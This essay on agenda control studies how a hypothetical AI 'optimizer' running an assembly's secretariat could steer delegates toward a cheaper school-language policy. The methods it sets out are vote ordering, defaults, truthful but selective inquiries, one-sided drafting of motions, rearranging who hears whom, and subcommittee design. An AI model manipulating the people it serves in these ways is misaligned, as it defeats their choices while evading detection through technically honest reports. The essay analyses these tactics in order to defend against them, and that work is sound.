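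The club could not vote on several hundred fleets two at a time, so somebody had to write a short series of questions, each of which would eliminate a whole group of fleets, as "one language or two?" does with the schools. Plott and Levine designed such a series, and the club ended up with the kind of fleet the two of them wanted. One meeting is weak evidence of the agenda's effect, since nobody knows what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda. Experiments with laboratory committees can compare agendas, and from this research Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, one could apparently control a group's decision "by controlling only the agenda". They added that they did not yet know the limits of that range.

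The early experiments restricted talk among the members, and several theories predicted that the agenda would matter less as people communicated more. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore designed an experiment to encourage discussion. The agenda remained a predominant factor in what the groups chose. This suggests that open debate may not be enough protection against agenda-setting, although the groups were small and had no stake in the outcome beyond the experiment.

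An agenda-setter has less power when the items on the agenda are unrelated, but can still gain by choosing their order. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had groups of three vote in turn on three proposals, any number of which could pass. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Participants often supported somebody else's proposal in the hope that the favour would be returned later, which gave early proposals a better chance. Purely selfish members would have rejected all three in any order, and a chair who controlled only the order would have gained nothing. Most chairs used the order to their own advantage. Members whose proposals came late supported the chair's proposal less often, but not by enough to deter the chairs. The chairs' advantage was particularly large when everyone could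 see how everyone else had voted. A secretariat has no vote to trade, but it could still put a favoured item early and benefit from the favours that delegates do for one another.

### Looking ahead and talking it over

The delegates have so far voted for whichever option they preferred at each stage, without thinking about the next vote. If they know one another's preferences and look ahead, the results change.

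Suppose Switch is to enter last. The elders can see that if Keep wins the first vote, it will then lose to Switch, which they like least. They therefore vote for Bilingual in the first round, against their own favourite, and together with the parents they carry it through both votes. The secretariat's plan has failed. But it could have planned for delegates who look ahead:

| Option that enters last | Result if delegates vote sincerely | Result if delegates look ahead |
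|---|---|---|
| Switch | Switch | Bilingual |
| Bilingual | Bilingual | Keep |
| Keep | Keep | Switch |

If Keep enters last, the parents reason that Bilingual would lose to it in the final vote, so they vote for Switch in the first. Switch then beats Keep. The elders might even have seen saving Keep for the final vote as a courtesy.

Strategic voting thus protects these delegates only if the secretariat misjudges how they will vote. It usually protects them better when there are more options. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, the theoretical literature held that an agenda-setter has nearly dictatorial influence over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. But that literature assumed a type of agenda, built from amendments, that legislatures often do not use. The setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, when free to choose any type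 of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows.

A more thorough defence is to remove the cycle. The school policies can be placed on a line from Keep through Bilingual to Switch. The elders and parents have *single-peaked* preferences on this line, meaning that each has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Only the youngest delegates do not have single-peaked preferences, because they rank Bilingual last. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative, and the order of voting no longer matters.

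Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for such a change in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced briefing papers and discuss an issue in moderated groups. Before and after deliberation on each issue, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on a common line. The share tended to rise, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated most effectively. Participants came closer to agreeing on what the disagreement was about, which is enough to make cycles rarer, even though they did not generally come to agree on the best policy.

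In the assembly, the rankings of 60 of the 90 delegates already fit the line. If discussion persuaded 16 of the youngest that a bilingual school could work, so that they ranked Bilingual second and Keep last, Bilingual would beat Keep by 46 to 44 and Switch by 60 to 30. Bilingual would win whatever the order of the pairwise votes, so a fairly modest change of mind can stop the secretariat from deciding the result by choosing that order.

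The agenda-setter can still leave options off the ballot. Even if all 30 of the youngest delegates changed their minds, a vote between only Switch and Keep would still go to Switch, 60 to 30. Leaving options out works even without a cycle in majority preferences, which an agenda-setter would need in order to exploit the order of votes.

### One proposal and a default

The shortest ballot has one proposal on it. If the proposal fails, a default takes effect, and voters can gain nothing by voting strategically, since there is no later vote to look ahead to. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this situation in 1978. Policies lie on a line, preferences are single-peaked, and the median voter's ideal is *m*. If the default is *q*, and the median voter dislikes departures in either direction equally, a proposal *x* can pass when

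> |x − m| ≤ |q − m|.

The setter can therefore get any outcome between the default, *q*, and 2*m* − *q*, which is just as far from the median voter's ideal, *m*, but on the other side.

Suppose the schools teach 30 lessons a week and the median delegate wants 15 of them in the ancestral language. If the present 27 will continue unless the assembly approves a change, an optimizer that sets the agenda and wants as few as possible can propose 3 and win, because 3 is no further from 15 than 27 is. If the default were 18, it could go no lower than 12, and if the default were 15, it could not change the number. The setter gains most when the default is furthest from what the median voter wants, so a setter that can also choose the default can influence the result through both the default and the proposal.

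The default can be something other than the policies under discussion. If the ministry will close the people's schools unless the assembly adopts a policy by the end of term, the default is no schools. Even the elders prefer Switch to that, so the secretariat can propose Switch alone and get it by 90 votes to none. It could get a unanimous vote for Keep or Bilingual in the same way.

One might try to detect this by checking whether the result leaves anyone worse off. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) gives precise measures of this sort, for experiments in which one AI representative makes a sole final offer and three vote on it. If *u*ᵢ(*p*) is what plan *p* is worth to constituency *i*, and *s* is the fallback, the number of constituencies that strictly gain is

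> G(p) = number of i for which uᵢ(p) > uᵢ(s).

A plan is a mutual gain if *G* = 3, and "harmful exclusion" occurs if the adopted plan leaves any constituency with less than its fallback. These measures are useful for a bargain with an acceptable fallback. When the fallback is closure, though, *G* = 3 for Keep, Bilingual and Switch, and none of them causes harmful exclusion, so whichever policy the secretariat picked gets a perfect score.

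### The vote on the Indian Reorganization Act

When the United States government asked Native American tribes to vote on the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, it made acceptance the default. The Act applied to every reservation unless its members voted to exclude themselves. It stopped the division of reservation land into individual plots, set up a loan fund and gave tribes a framework for forming governments that the federal government would recognise.

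Haas (1947), in *Ten Years of Tribal Government Under I. R. A*, explains that a tribe was at first excluded from the Indian Reorganization Act only if a majority of everyone *entitled* to vote voted against it. Staying home therefore had the same effect as voting to accept. If 60% of a tribe's adults voted, more than 83% of those voters would have had to vote no. At Fort Totten in North Dakota, in November 1934, 233 people voted against the Act and 144 voted for it, but 521 were eligible, so under this rule the opponents were 28 votes short.

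In June 1935 Congress changed the rule so that a majority of those voting was enough to reject the Act, provided that at least 30% of those eligible took part. The change also covered elections already held, which made Fort Totten's 233 votes sufficient. Where turnout was lower, the Act still applied by default. At Walker River in Nevada, people voted 41 to 37 against the Act, but only 26% of the 301 eligible voters took part, and Haas lists the reservation among those where the Act applied because turnout was too low.

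Haas counts 258 elections, in which 181 tribes (129,750 people) accepted the Act and 77 tribes (86,365 people) rejected it. Another 14 groups came under the Act without holding an election to exclude themselves. The default mattered where opinion was close or turnout was low, but it cannot explain most of the acceptances. At Fort Apache in Arizona, for instance, 726 people voted for the Act and 21 against, so its supporters were a majority of all 1,340 eligible adults.

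Tribes had a chance to shape the plan before it was finished. While Congress was debating the bill, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, John Collier, and his aides attended ten meetings with delegations from the reservations. *Getting Out the Vote* (White 2024) describes conferences and mock votes across the country at which people asked questions and suggested amendments. Tribes that accepted the Act could then vote on their own constitutions. At the Jicarilla Apache vote in 1937, Albert Velarde, who was in charge of the voting, made a last appeal to the voters in Apache, and they ratified the constitution. Haas reports that committees of tribal members drafted these constitutions, with government help only where they needed it, but Haas was chief counsel of the agency that gave the help and so was hardly a neutral witness. Many provisions were substantially the same across the constitutions.

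Officials also pressed tribes to vote yes. White quotes one text warning that tribes which did not organise would "merely drift to the rear of the great advance". A tribe that rejected the Act needed a special act of Congress to vote on it again, whereas a tribe that rejected a draft constitution could vote on another. By 1947, according to Haas, existing law did not let tribes join or leave the Act. The process thus favoured the government's policy by default, but members took a real part in it and many rejected the policy.

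Whether a turnout threshold favours acceptance depends on what happens when too few people vote. The 30% requirement also applied to votes on constitutions, where low turnout meant that nothing changed. The threshold that had brought Walker River under the Act could therefore keep another tribe from adopting a constitution that most of its voters wanted. In the 1960s the Bureau of Indian Affairs told Interior Secretary Udall that low turnout often invalidated tribal elections, and proposed measuring turnout only among people who had registered.

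### When an AI system drafts the proposals

Someone who drafts proposals for a group can steer it without excluding anyone else from the ballot, and AI systems are now good at drafting. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a mediator from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its developers published their results in 2024, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

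Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts candidate statements, for example 32 of them, that might express common ground. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system combines these predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, and returns the winner or the top few. Members rank the statements they are shown and write criticisms of the winning statement. The system then drafts revised statements, and the members vote again.

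*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that in experiments with 5,734 UK residents, participants rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the group, and its revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their share.

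This record is impressive, and the simulated election is a safeguard because anyone can inspect the counting rule. But the election can only choose from the 32 drafts it is given. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 system had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative, beyond a check that no two were identical. They write that the drafts would ideally mirror the spread of opinion in the group.

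An optimizer in the secretariat's position could exploit this gap without tampering with the vote count. It could draft 32 resolutions that all adopt Switch but add different things, such as a museum of the ancestral language, a yearly festival, or evening classes for adults. The election would select the most popular resolution. The delegates' criticisms would then improve it, and support would probably rise with every round, even though no delegate would ever have ranked it against Keep.

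The predicted rankings could also be inaccurate. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be less accurate about the preferences of people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in other languages. In the assembly those people would be the elders, so even an honestly run system might mispredict the rankings of the camp that most wants Keep. If the drafts were representative and the rankings matched the delegates' actual preferences, every majority in the cycle would still be the same size, so the Schulze method would return a three-way tie and the designers' tie-breaking rule would decide the outcome.

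Some critics object to the machine's aim as well as its components. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of target, training data and aggregation method already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. A people that wanted to record a lasting disagreement about its schools would get little help from a system that searches for statements everyone can endorse.

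A drafter may also change the substance of proposals while tidying their wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes tests in which language models improved people's posts on contested topics such as feminism and abortion. One model shifted the average stance towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where the shift was towards "against". Across models and topics, the shift tended to follow the opinion the model gave when asked directly (a correlation of 0.41), even when the instructions were to preserve the writer's meaning. On abortion, making the prefix in the instructions more conservative weakened the shift and eventually reversed it. Whoever writes the secretariat's instructions could therefore shift the stance of every motion it handles.

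Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found something similar in live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. But in the larger of the two studies, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one type of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with another. Judging from the transcripts, this may be because facilitators kept summarising the divisions that participants had proposed, which made unusual suggestions look more established than they were. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it seemed to include everyone, although participation was no more equal.

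Nobody had told these facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. A facilitator with a preference could choose which suggestions to repeat, and a delegate reading the transcript would find only accurate summaries. However, the analysis of steering was exploratory and included no human facilitators for comparison. People who summarise a meeting may well have the same effect.

Other designs do not seem to steer participants' opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI system helped people reflect on policy questions as part of group deliberation. Their opinions changed no more overall than those of people in the two comparison conditions, even though their groups converged most. Tessler and colleagues likewise report no statistical relationship in the 2024 experiments between bias in the Habermas Machine's statements and changes in participants'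 beliefs. These results are reassuring about AI assistance in general, but less so about a system with a stake in the outcome. An agenda-setter can also influence the outcome without changing anyone's beliefs.

The natural remedy is for delegates to write their own motions, if the rules allow it, but they would still be at a disadvantage. The Habermas Machine produces in seconds what takes a human mediator several minutes, while participants, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would let each delegate answer the secretariat's drafts as fast as the secretariat produces them. That would help the assembly only if the representatives did not come from the same optimizer as the drafts.

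## Controlling what members know

Delegates who write their own motions still have to ask the secretariat what each policy would do. Suppose the delegates all want whatever is best for the people's children and are deciding whether to replace the present policy, Keep, with Switch. They think there is a 30% chance that Switch would be better, and will approve it if the evidence raises that to 50% or more. The secretariat wants Switch whether or not it is better for the children, because Switch is cheaper to serve. The secretariat is not allowed to lie and must publish everything it finds.

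### An honest inquiry designed to persuade

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much an adviser can achieve under such rules. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, then must report the full results to a judge who knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction. The numbers in their example fit the school decision exactly.

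With no inquiry, the delegates reject Switch. With an inquiry that settles the matter, they approve it 30% of the time. The secretariat can do better with something in between, such as a two-year trial in a few schools that measures only exam results. Say that if Switch is better for the children, exam results are certain to rise. If it is worse, results fall in four cases out of seven. In the other three they rise anyway, and the harm appears where the trial does not look, for instance in children who can no longer talk to their grandparents. In 100 such decisions, the delegates could expect the following:

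| | Results rise | Results fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch is better | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Switch is worse | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When results rise, Switch has a 50% chance (30 out of 60) of being better, and the delegates approve it. When results fall, they know that it is worse. They therefore approve Switch 60% of the time, even though they know that it is better only 30% of the time and know who designed the trial and why.

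No other inquiry could raise that figure. Rational people cannot expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction, because if they did, they would have moved already. The beliefs the delegates might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must therefore average out at the belief they started with. Let *p* be that starting belief, *t* the belief at which they approve, and *a* the probability of approval. Each approval requires a belief of at least *t*, and no belief can be lower than zero, so

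> p ≥ a × t, which gives a ≤ p/t = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

To reach this limit, the secretariat needs an inquiry in which bad news is conclusive and good news is only just good enough.

The trial does not make the delegates right more often. If they had rejected Switch without a trial, they would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the trial they are also right in 70, approving a better policy in 30 cases and rejecting a worse one in 40.

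The model assumes that the secretariat commits to a design for its inquiry and reports the result, whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the adviser may withhold results, provided that the audience knows which inquiry took place and can check any claim the adviser makes. The audience then treats silence as bad news. Some institutions already impose such conditions. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. An adviser who cannot commit can do no better than one who can, so 60% is the most any adviser can achieve with delegates like these.

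The delegates must also reason by Bayes' rule, share the secretariat's starting belief and have no other source of evidence. *Competition in Persuasion*, by Wu and Ye, reports strong support for the model in a laboratory test with a single adviser. Advisers chose noisy evidence, and the people they advised followed their suggestions.

The secretariat's advantage also depends on the vote being a choice between two policies. If the delegates instead set the number of majority-language lessons in proportion to their belief, with 30 lessons for certainty, they would choose nine on average (30 × 0.3) whatever inquiry the secretariat designed. A yes-or-no vote makes the whole policy depend on whether belief crosses 50%, so the secretariat only has to raise belief above that level. Where a policy can be decided in small steps, doing so would give some protection.

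### Evidence that splits a majority

Delegates with conflicting interests can be even easier to steer. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to voting groups, and one of its examples can be adapted to the schools. Suppose 30 of the 90 delegates come from each of three villages. Under Switch, the ministry would build one large school in one village and close the small schools in the other two. Each village is equally likely to get the new school, and its delegates would gain 1.1 if it did and lose 1 if it did not.

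Without a survey, every delegate expects to lose 0.3 on average from Switch, since (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3, and the assembly rejects it unanimously. If a survey named the site, delegates from the two losing villages would reject Switch by 60 votes to 30. But if the secretariat commissions a survey that only identifies one village where the school cannot go, each of the other two villages has an even chance of getting it. Their delegates then expect to gain (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05 and approve Switch by 60 votes to 30. Switch passes whichever village the survey excludes. Before the survey, each delegate could therefore expect to lose 0.3 as a result of it, even though everything in it would be true.

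Alonso and Câmara prove that, under simple majority rule, an inquiry designed in this way always leaves a majority of voters no better off than without it. It can leave a majority worse off even when all the voters would agree if they knew the truth, because partial evidence can give them reasons to disagree.

A stricter voting rule helps. Under unanimity, no voter can expect to lose from the adviser's influence, because the same evidence has to convince everyone. In the village case, any rule requiring more than 60 votes would defeat Switch. In the exam trial, suppose a two-thirds majority requires the support of some delegates who will approve Switch only if they are at least 75% sure it is the better policy. The secretariat's best chance of success then falls to 0.3/0.75, or 40%, and Switch would be the better policy in three-quarters of the cases in which it passed. But a stricter rule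 can also block good changes, and it would help an optimizer whose goal was to keep the default.

Delegates could threaten to reject Switch unless the inquiry settles the matter completely. Alonso and Câmara think voters in a similar position would gain from committing to such a threat, but doubt that they could keep the commitment. If the secretariat produced strong but incomplete evidence for Switch, a majority would want to approve it and would have no reason to carry out the threat.

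In another version of the model, the secretariat can show the facts privately to a well-chosen endorser, who then says whatever they like. This works as well for the secretariat as designing an inquiry. The best endorser is someone who favours Switch more than the delegates do but less than the secretariat does. In the assembly, this might be a respected head teacher who doesn't know they were chosen for their views.

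The secretariat can also influence the vote by answering delegates one at a time. Suppose the school is going to the first village. The secretariat tells delegates from the second village that the third is out of the running, delegates from the third that the second is out, and delegates from the first that one of the others is out. Anyone who takes these true answers at face value will think their own village has an even chance, and Switch will pass by 90 votes to none. Careful delegates might ask why the secretariat had mentioned that particular village, and conclude that their own chance was still one in three. It would be easier for delegates from the second and third villages to share their answers and work out where the school was going, so the secretariat has an interest in who talks to whom.

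### Deciding who hears whom

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, used a voting game to study this kind of influence. Twenty-four players were split into two parties of 12. For four minutes they could change their voting intention while watching a poll of some of the other players. If a party's final share of the vote passed 60%, its members earned 2 and the losers 0.5. If neither party's did, nobody earned anything. Most players therefore had a reason to give way if their own side seemed likely to lose. The polls were accurate, and the researchers varied only whose intentions appeared in whose poll.

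To see how this can favour one side, take 12 delegates who support Switch and 12 who support Keep. Each hears from six others and has six listeners. In an even arrangement, everyone hears three people from each side. The secretariat could arrange the meetings differently:

| Delegates | Supporters of Switch they hear | Supporters of Keep they hear |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 supporters of Switch | 4 | 2 |
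| 6 supporters of Keep | 4 | 2 |
| The other 6 supporters of Keep | 0 | 6 |

Now 18 of the 24 delegates hear mostly from supporters of Switch, although each delegate has as many listeners as before. Keep's supporters use half their influence on six people who already agree with them. Parties create the same effect when they draw electoral districts that pack their opponents into a few safe seats.

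Stewart and colleagues measure the advantage as an *influence gap*. If Δ is the share of the people a player hears who belong to the player's own party, the player's score is

> a = Δ if Δ ≥ 1/2, and a = −(1 − Δ) otherwise.

The gap is the difference between the two parties' average scores. Here all of Switch's supporters score 2/3. Half of Keep's supporters score −2/3 and the other half score 1, for an average of 1/6, so the gap is 1/2, the same as in the main experiment.

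The experiments involved 2,520 people recruited online. With even polls, the parties got roughly equal shares of the vote. With a gap of 1/2, the favoured party averaged 57% and got as much as 67%. An average of 57% is less than two extra votes among 24 players, but in an assembly of 90 it would turn a tie into a vote of 51 to 39. Six automated players that never changed their votes produced an average of only 53%, even when placed where they would have the most effect.

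Members of the disadvantaged side could defend themselves by also talking more to each other. When both parties did this, neither had an advantage, but groups reached a decision in only 15% of games, compared with 55% when the polls were even. If the assembly deadlocked, the default would take effect, and the secretariat may have helped to choose it.

The participants were strangers who played for a few minutes on behalf of a colour and had no arguments to weigh. Delegates who care about their schools would probably give way less easily. Stewart and colleagues did find significant differences between parties in bill co-sponsorship patterns in six of eight European legislative chambers. This suggests that lopsided networks are common, but it doesn't show that they have changed the result of any real vote.

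### How persuasive AI systems are

So far the secretariat has not argued for anything, but if it did, it would probably argue better than any of the delegates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them.

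The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. After two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, they moved it 9.7 points. AI systems averaged about 13.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. An AI system raised donations by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

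The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false. This is worrying if the persuader is lying, but it also means that an honest secretariat loses little persuasiveness, as long as it can find enough true claims in favour of Switch.

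Persuading people who have not agreed to a debate is much harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in their daily lives. After four ordinary weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end. Measured as votes on a concrete proposal, the stealth effect was 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was 21 points.

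One reason was that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it touches on work and money, and they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Even so, 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered an argument about it. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

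### Steering a culture slowly

These results give little reason to think that an optimizer could change a people's mind by dropping hints for years, since weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. But the assembly's secretariat has an easier task than that chatbot, because delegates come to it to ask about the schools. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that they had instructed to be either positive about social media or balanced. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The topics and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but slanted answers seem to work considerably better when people have come to discuss the subject.

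Persuasion also only has to last until the vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the delegates adopted Switch on the day they were most persuaded, the schools would have been teaching in the majority language for months by the time they changed their minds. They could vote to change back, but after enough years few teachers might be left who could teach in the ancestral language. The gap between open and covert persuasion therefore suggests that an optimizer would steer a culture more effectively with a few strong pushes at moments of decision than with constant light pressure.

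Such experiments cannot show what happens over generations. They compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, and most of the participants already had an opinion. A child who has learned from the same assistant since the age of four has no earlier opinion to compare against, and if every child in the culture uses it, there is no untreated group either. The experiments also don't track what persuaded people teach their children, or measure the kind of feedback between people and AI systems that the lock-in hypothesis describes.

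Small effects on individuals can also produce large effects on a group. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups of people invented shared categories for unfamiliar things. Weak biases in individual judgment predicted which categories a group would settle on, even though its members thought quite differently from one another. Those biases were people's own, and it is unknown whether a slant in an AI system would work in the same way.

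Regular surveys might not give much warning either. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that the tools that measure a culture now also influence it, which makes them worse at predicting where it is heading even as they describe its present state more precisely.

### Rivals, private research and distrust

The most promising defence is a second adviser with the opposite interest. Suppose the elders hire one who wants Keep and can commission another study after the exam trial. If exam results rise, the delegates are exactly 50% sure that Switch is better. The elders' adviser can then design a study that usually lowers this to 49% and otherwise proves that Switch is better. Since the delegates' belief after the study must still be 50% on average, the study proves Switch better only about 2% of the time, and the delegates reject Switch the other 98% of the time.

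An opponent could weaken any evidence short of proof in the same way, so the secretariat's best response is to commission an inquiry that establishes from the start whether Switch is better. The delegates then approve Switch in exactly the 30% of cases where it is better, which is half the secretariat's success rate without a rival.

Other models support this conclusion under different conditions. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica find that more competition tends to bring out more information when advisers can choose any kind of evidence. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), where advisers promote rival proposals, each discloses more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) shows that people can get the full benefit of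 the available information even if they consult only one adviser, as long as they can choose among several who are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. In the laboratory, Wu and Ye found that two competing advisers together revealed more than one alone.

But the rivals need different goals and similar means. Five assistants that can all serve Switch most cheaply would give the delegates little more protection than one. Even if the elders' adviser favors Keep, it needs money for another study and time to finish it before the vote.

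Delegates can also gather their own evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who has just seen evidence of guilt would gain from even a little more information, because the prosecutor's evidence leaves the judge exactly undecided. The same is true of delegates after a successful exam trial. A teacher in one of the trial schools might notice that the children had stopped talking to their grandparents, and one such report could be enough to change the vote. If the secretariat expected this, it might have to design a better trial, though many delegates would probably rely on the secretariat for that evidence.

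Distrust does little to help the delegates in the model, because they already know that the secretariat wants Switch and allow for it. If they ignored the exam trial altogether, they would be right just as often as if they followed it. If the secretariat made the trial slightly more informative than it had to, the delegates would do better to follow the results.

Real people who suspect bias may react more strongly than this, as some of the chatbot's users did. But the participants in that experiment kept using the chatbot as much as before, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

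### Why truthfulness and balance are not enough

Requiring the optimizer to be truthful would not rule out any of the methods of steering in the school examples. Exam results did rise, the school could not go to the village that the survey excluded, and the delegates held the opinions that others heard from them.

Requiring balance as well would help with slanted argument. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and watch for changes in its answers. But a balance requirement would not change the rearranged meetings, where the delegates already have equal numbers of listeners. The secretariat could also meet the requirement by giving both sides equal space to comment on the exam results, even if nobody had asked about grandparents.

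A stricter rule would require the most informative inquiry available. This works in the model because everyone knows what the inquiry is about. In *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's note on applying the model to persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. For the schools, somebody would have to decide whether "better for the children" means exam results, later income or close ties with the old, and the delegates may disagree about that more than about any fact. The political theorist Robert Dahl's requirement of "enlightened understanding", that citizens have the chance to learn what they need to judge well, faces the same difficulty. The secretariat's choice of measure might also gradually change what the delegates count as a benefit.

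An auditor could check whether the secretariat would have proposed the same trial if Keep had been the cheapest policy. This could catch a biased choice of inquiry as well as a biased briefing. Alternatively, the delegates could decide what the inquiry should measure before anyone knows which measures favour Switch. But 90 people cannot easily design a study together, so they would probably leave it to a committee, and somebody would have to choose its members.

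## Choosing who deliberates and where

Suppose 25 delegates must choose between the present policy and a new one, Switch. Nine support Switch and 16 oppose it, so it would lose in a single meeting. The secretariat instead divides the delegates into five councils of five, under a rule that a policy passes if most councils adopt it. The secretariat puts three supporters of Switch in each of three councils. Those councils adopt Switch by three votes to two, the other two reject it unanimously, and Switch passes by three councils to two.

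With *m* councils of *k* members each, both odd numbers, the smallest number of supporters who can carry a policy is

> (m + 1)/2 × (k + 1)/2.

If five councils of five delegates each decide by majority, and a majority of councils decides the outcome, a group can control the result with three delegates in each of three councils. That is 9 of the 25 delegates, or 36%. The share falls towards a quarter as the councils become larger and more numerous. With a third layer, in which groups of councils vote as regions, it falls towards an eighth.

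In the full assembly of 90, Switch loses to Bilingual by 60 votes to 30. No reordering of the agenda can change that result, but the secretariat could change it by dividing the assembly into ten councils of nine. If it spread the 30 youngest delegates, who favor Switch, evenly across six councils, they would hold five of the nine seats in each, and Switch would beat Bilingual by six councils to four.

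Delegates would object to a seating plan openly designed to favour Switch. But a secretariat that knew their views could predict the result of grouping them by village, age, occupation or free evenings, and recommend whichever of these ordinary groupings favoured Switch. Drawing lots for seats would be a good defence, because the nine Switch supporters among the 25 delegates would land in the winning pattern only about once in 200 draws.

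A simpler defence would be to let all 25 delegates vote on whatever the councils decide, since the 16 opponents could then reject Switch. But a group with the final vote may still not get what most of its members prefer if smaller bodies decide what it votes on.

### Steering a group through its subcommittees

Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory. (Plott was one of the two members who had steered the flying club.) Groups of ten people chose one of 15 options, labelled A to O. Each participant earned between $0.17 and $2.50 a round, depending on how high the group's choice stood in the ranking the experimenters had assigned them. Six of the ten, though not always the same six, preferred A to any other option, so a group left to itself would probably have chosen A.

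An administrator wanted something else. The administrator could not change the options or the rankings, or pay anyone for a vote, but could divide the group into two subcommittees of five and decide which seven options each would consider. Option O, which everyone liked least, was the default. Each subcommittee sent one option to the full group, which chose between the two by majority vote.

To get B, for example, the administrator put A and G before a subcommittee in which three of the five members preferred G to A. In the other subcommittee, B could beat every other option on the list by at least three votes to two. The full group then chose between B and G, and six of the ten preferred B. Six of the ten also preferred A to B, but the first subcommittee had already eliminated A. The experimenters tried this arrangement six times, and B won every time.

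In the open design, any member except its proposer could second a motion. In the other design, only a chair named by the administrator could second a motion to change the option under discussion. Once the subcommittee was discussing the chair's favourite, it could not switch to another option unless the chair agreed. The administrator needed to know only the chair's favourite, whereas the open design relied on everyone's rankings. But the chair's veto can also leave a subcommittee stuck on an option other than the chair's favourite, when the chair and the majority disagree about what should replace it. Plott and Merlob therefore expected the chair design to work only 40% of the time.

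| | Any member can second | Only the chair can second |
|---|---|---|
| Group decisions expected to match the target | 30 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Group decisions that matched it | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Participants who thought results reflected preferences | 80% | 25% |
| Participants who thought the process fair | 55% | 15% |

Picking one of the 15 options at random would have matched the target about 6% of the time, or twice in 30 decisions. The administrator therefore had nearly complete control under the open design. The result for chairs is weaker than the comparison with chance suggests. Five of the ten successes came from one target, C, and the groups chose A nine times, almost as often as they chose what the administrator wanted.

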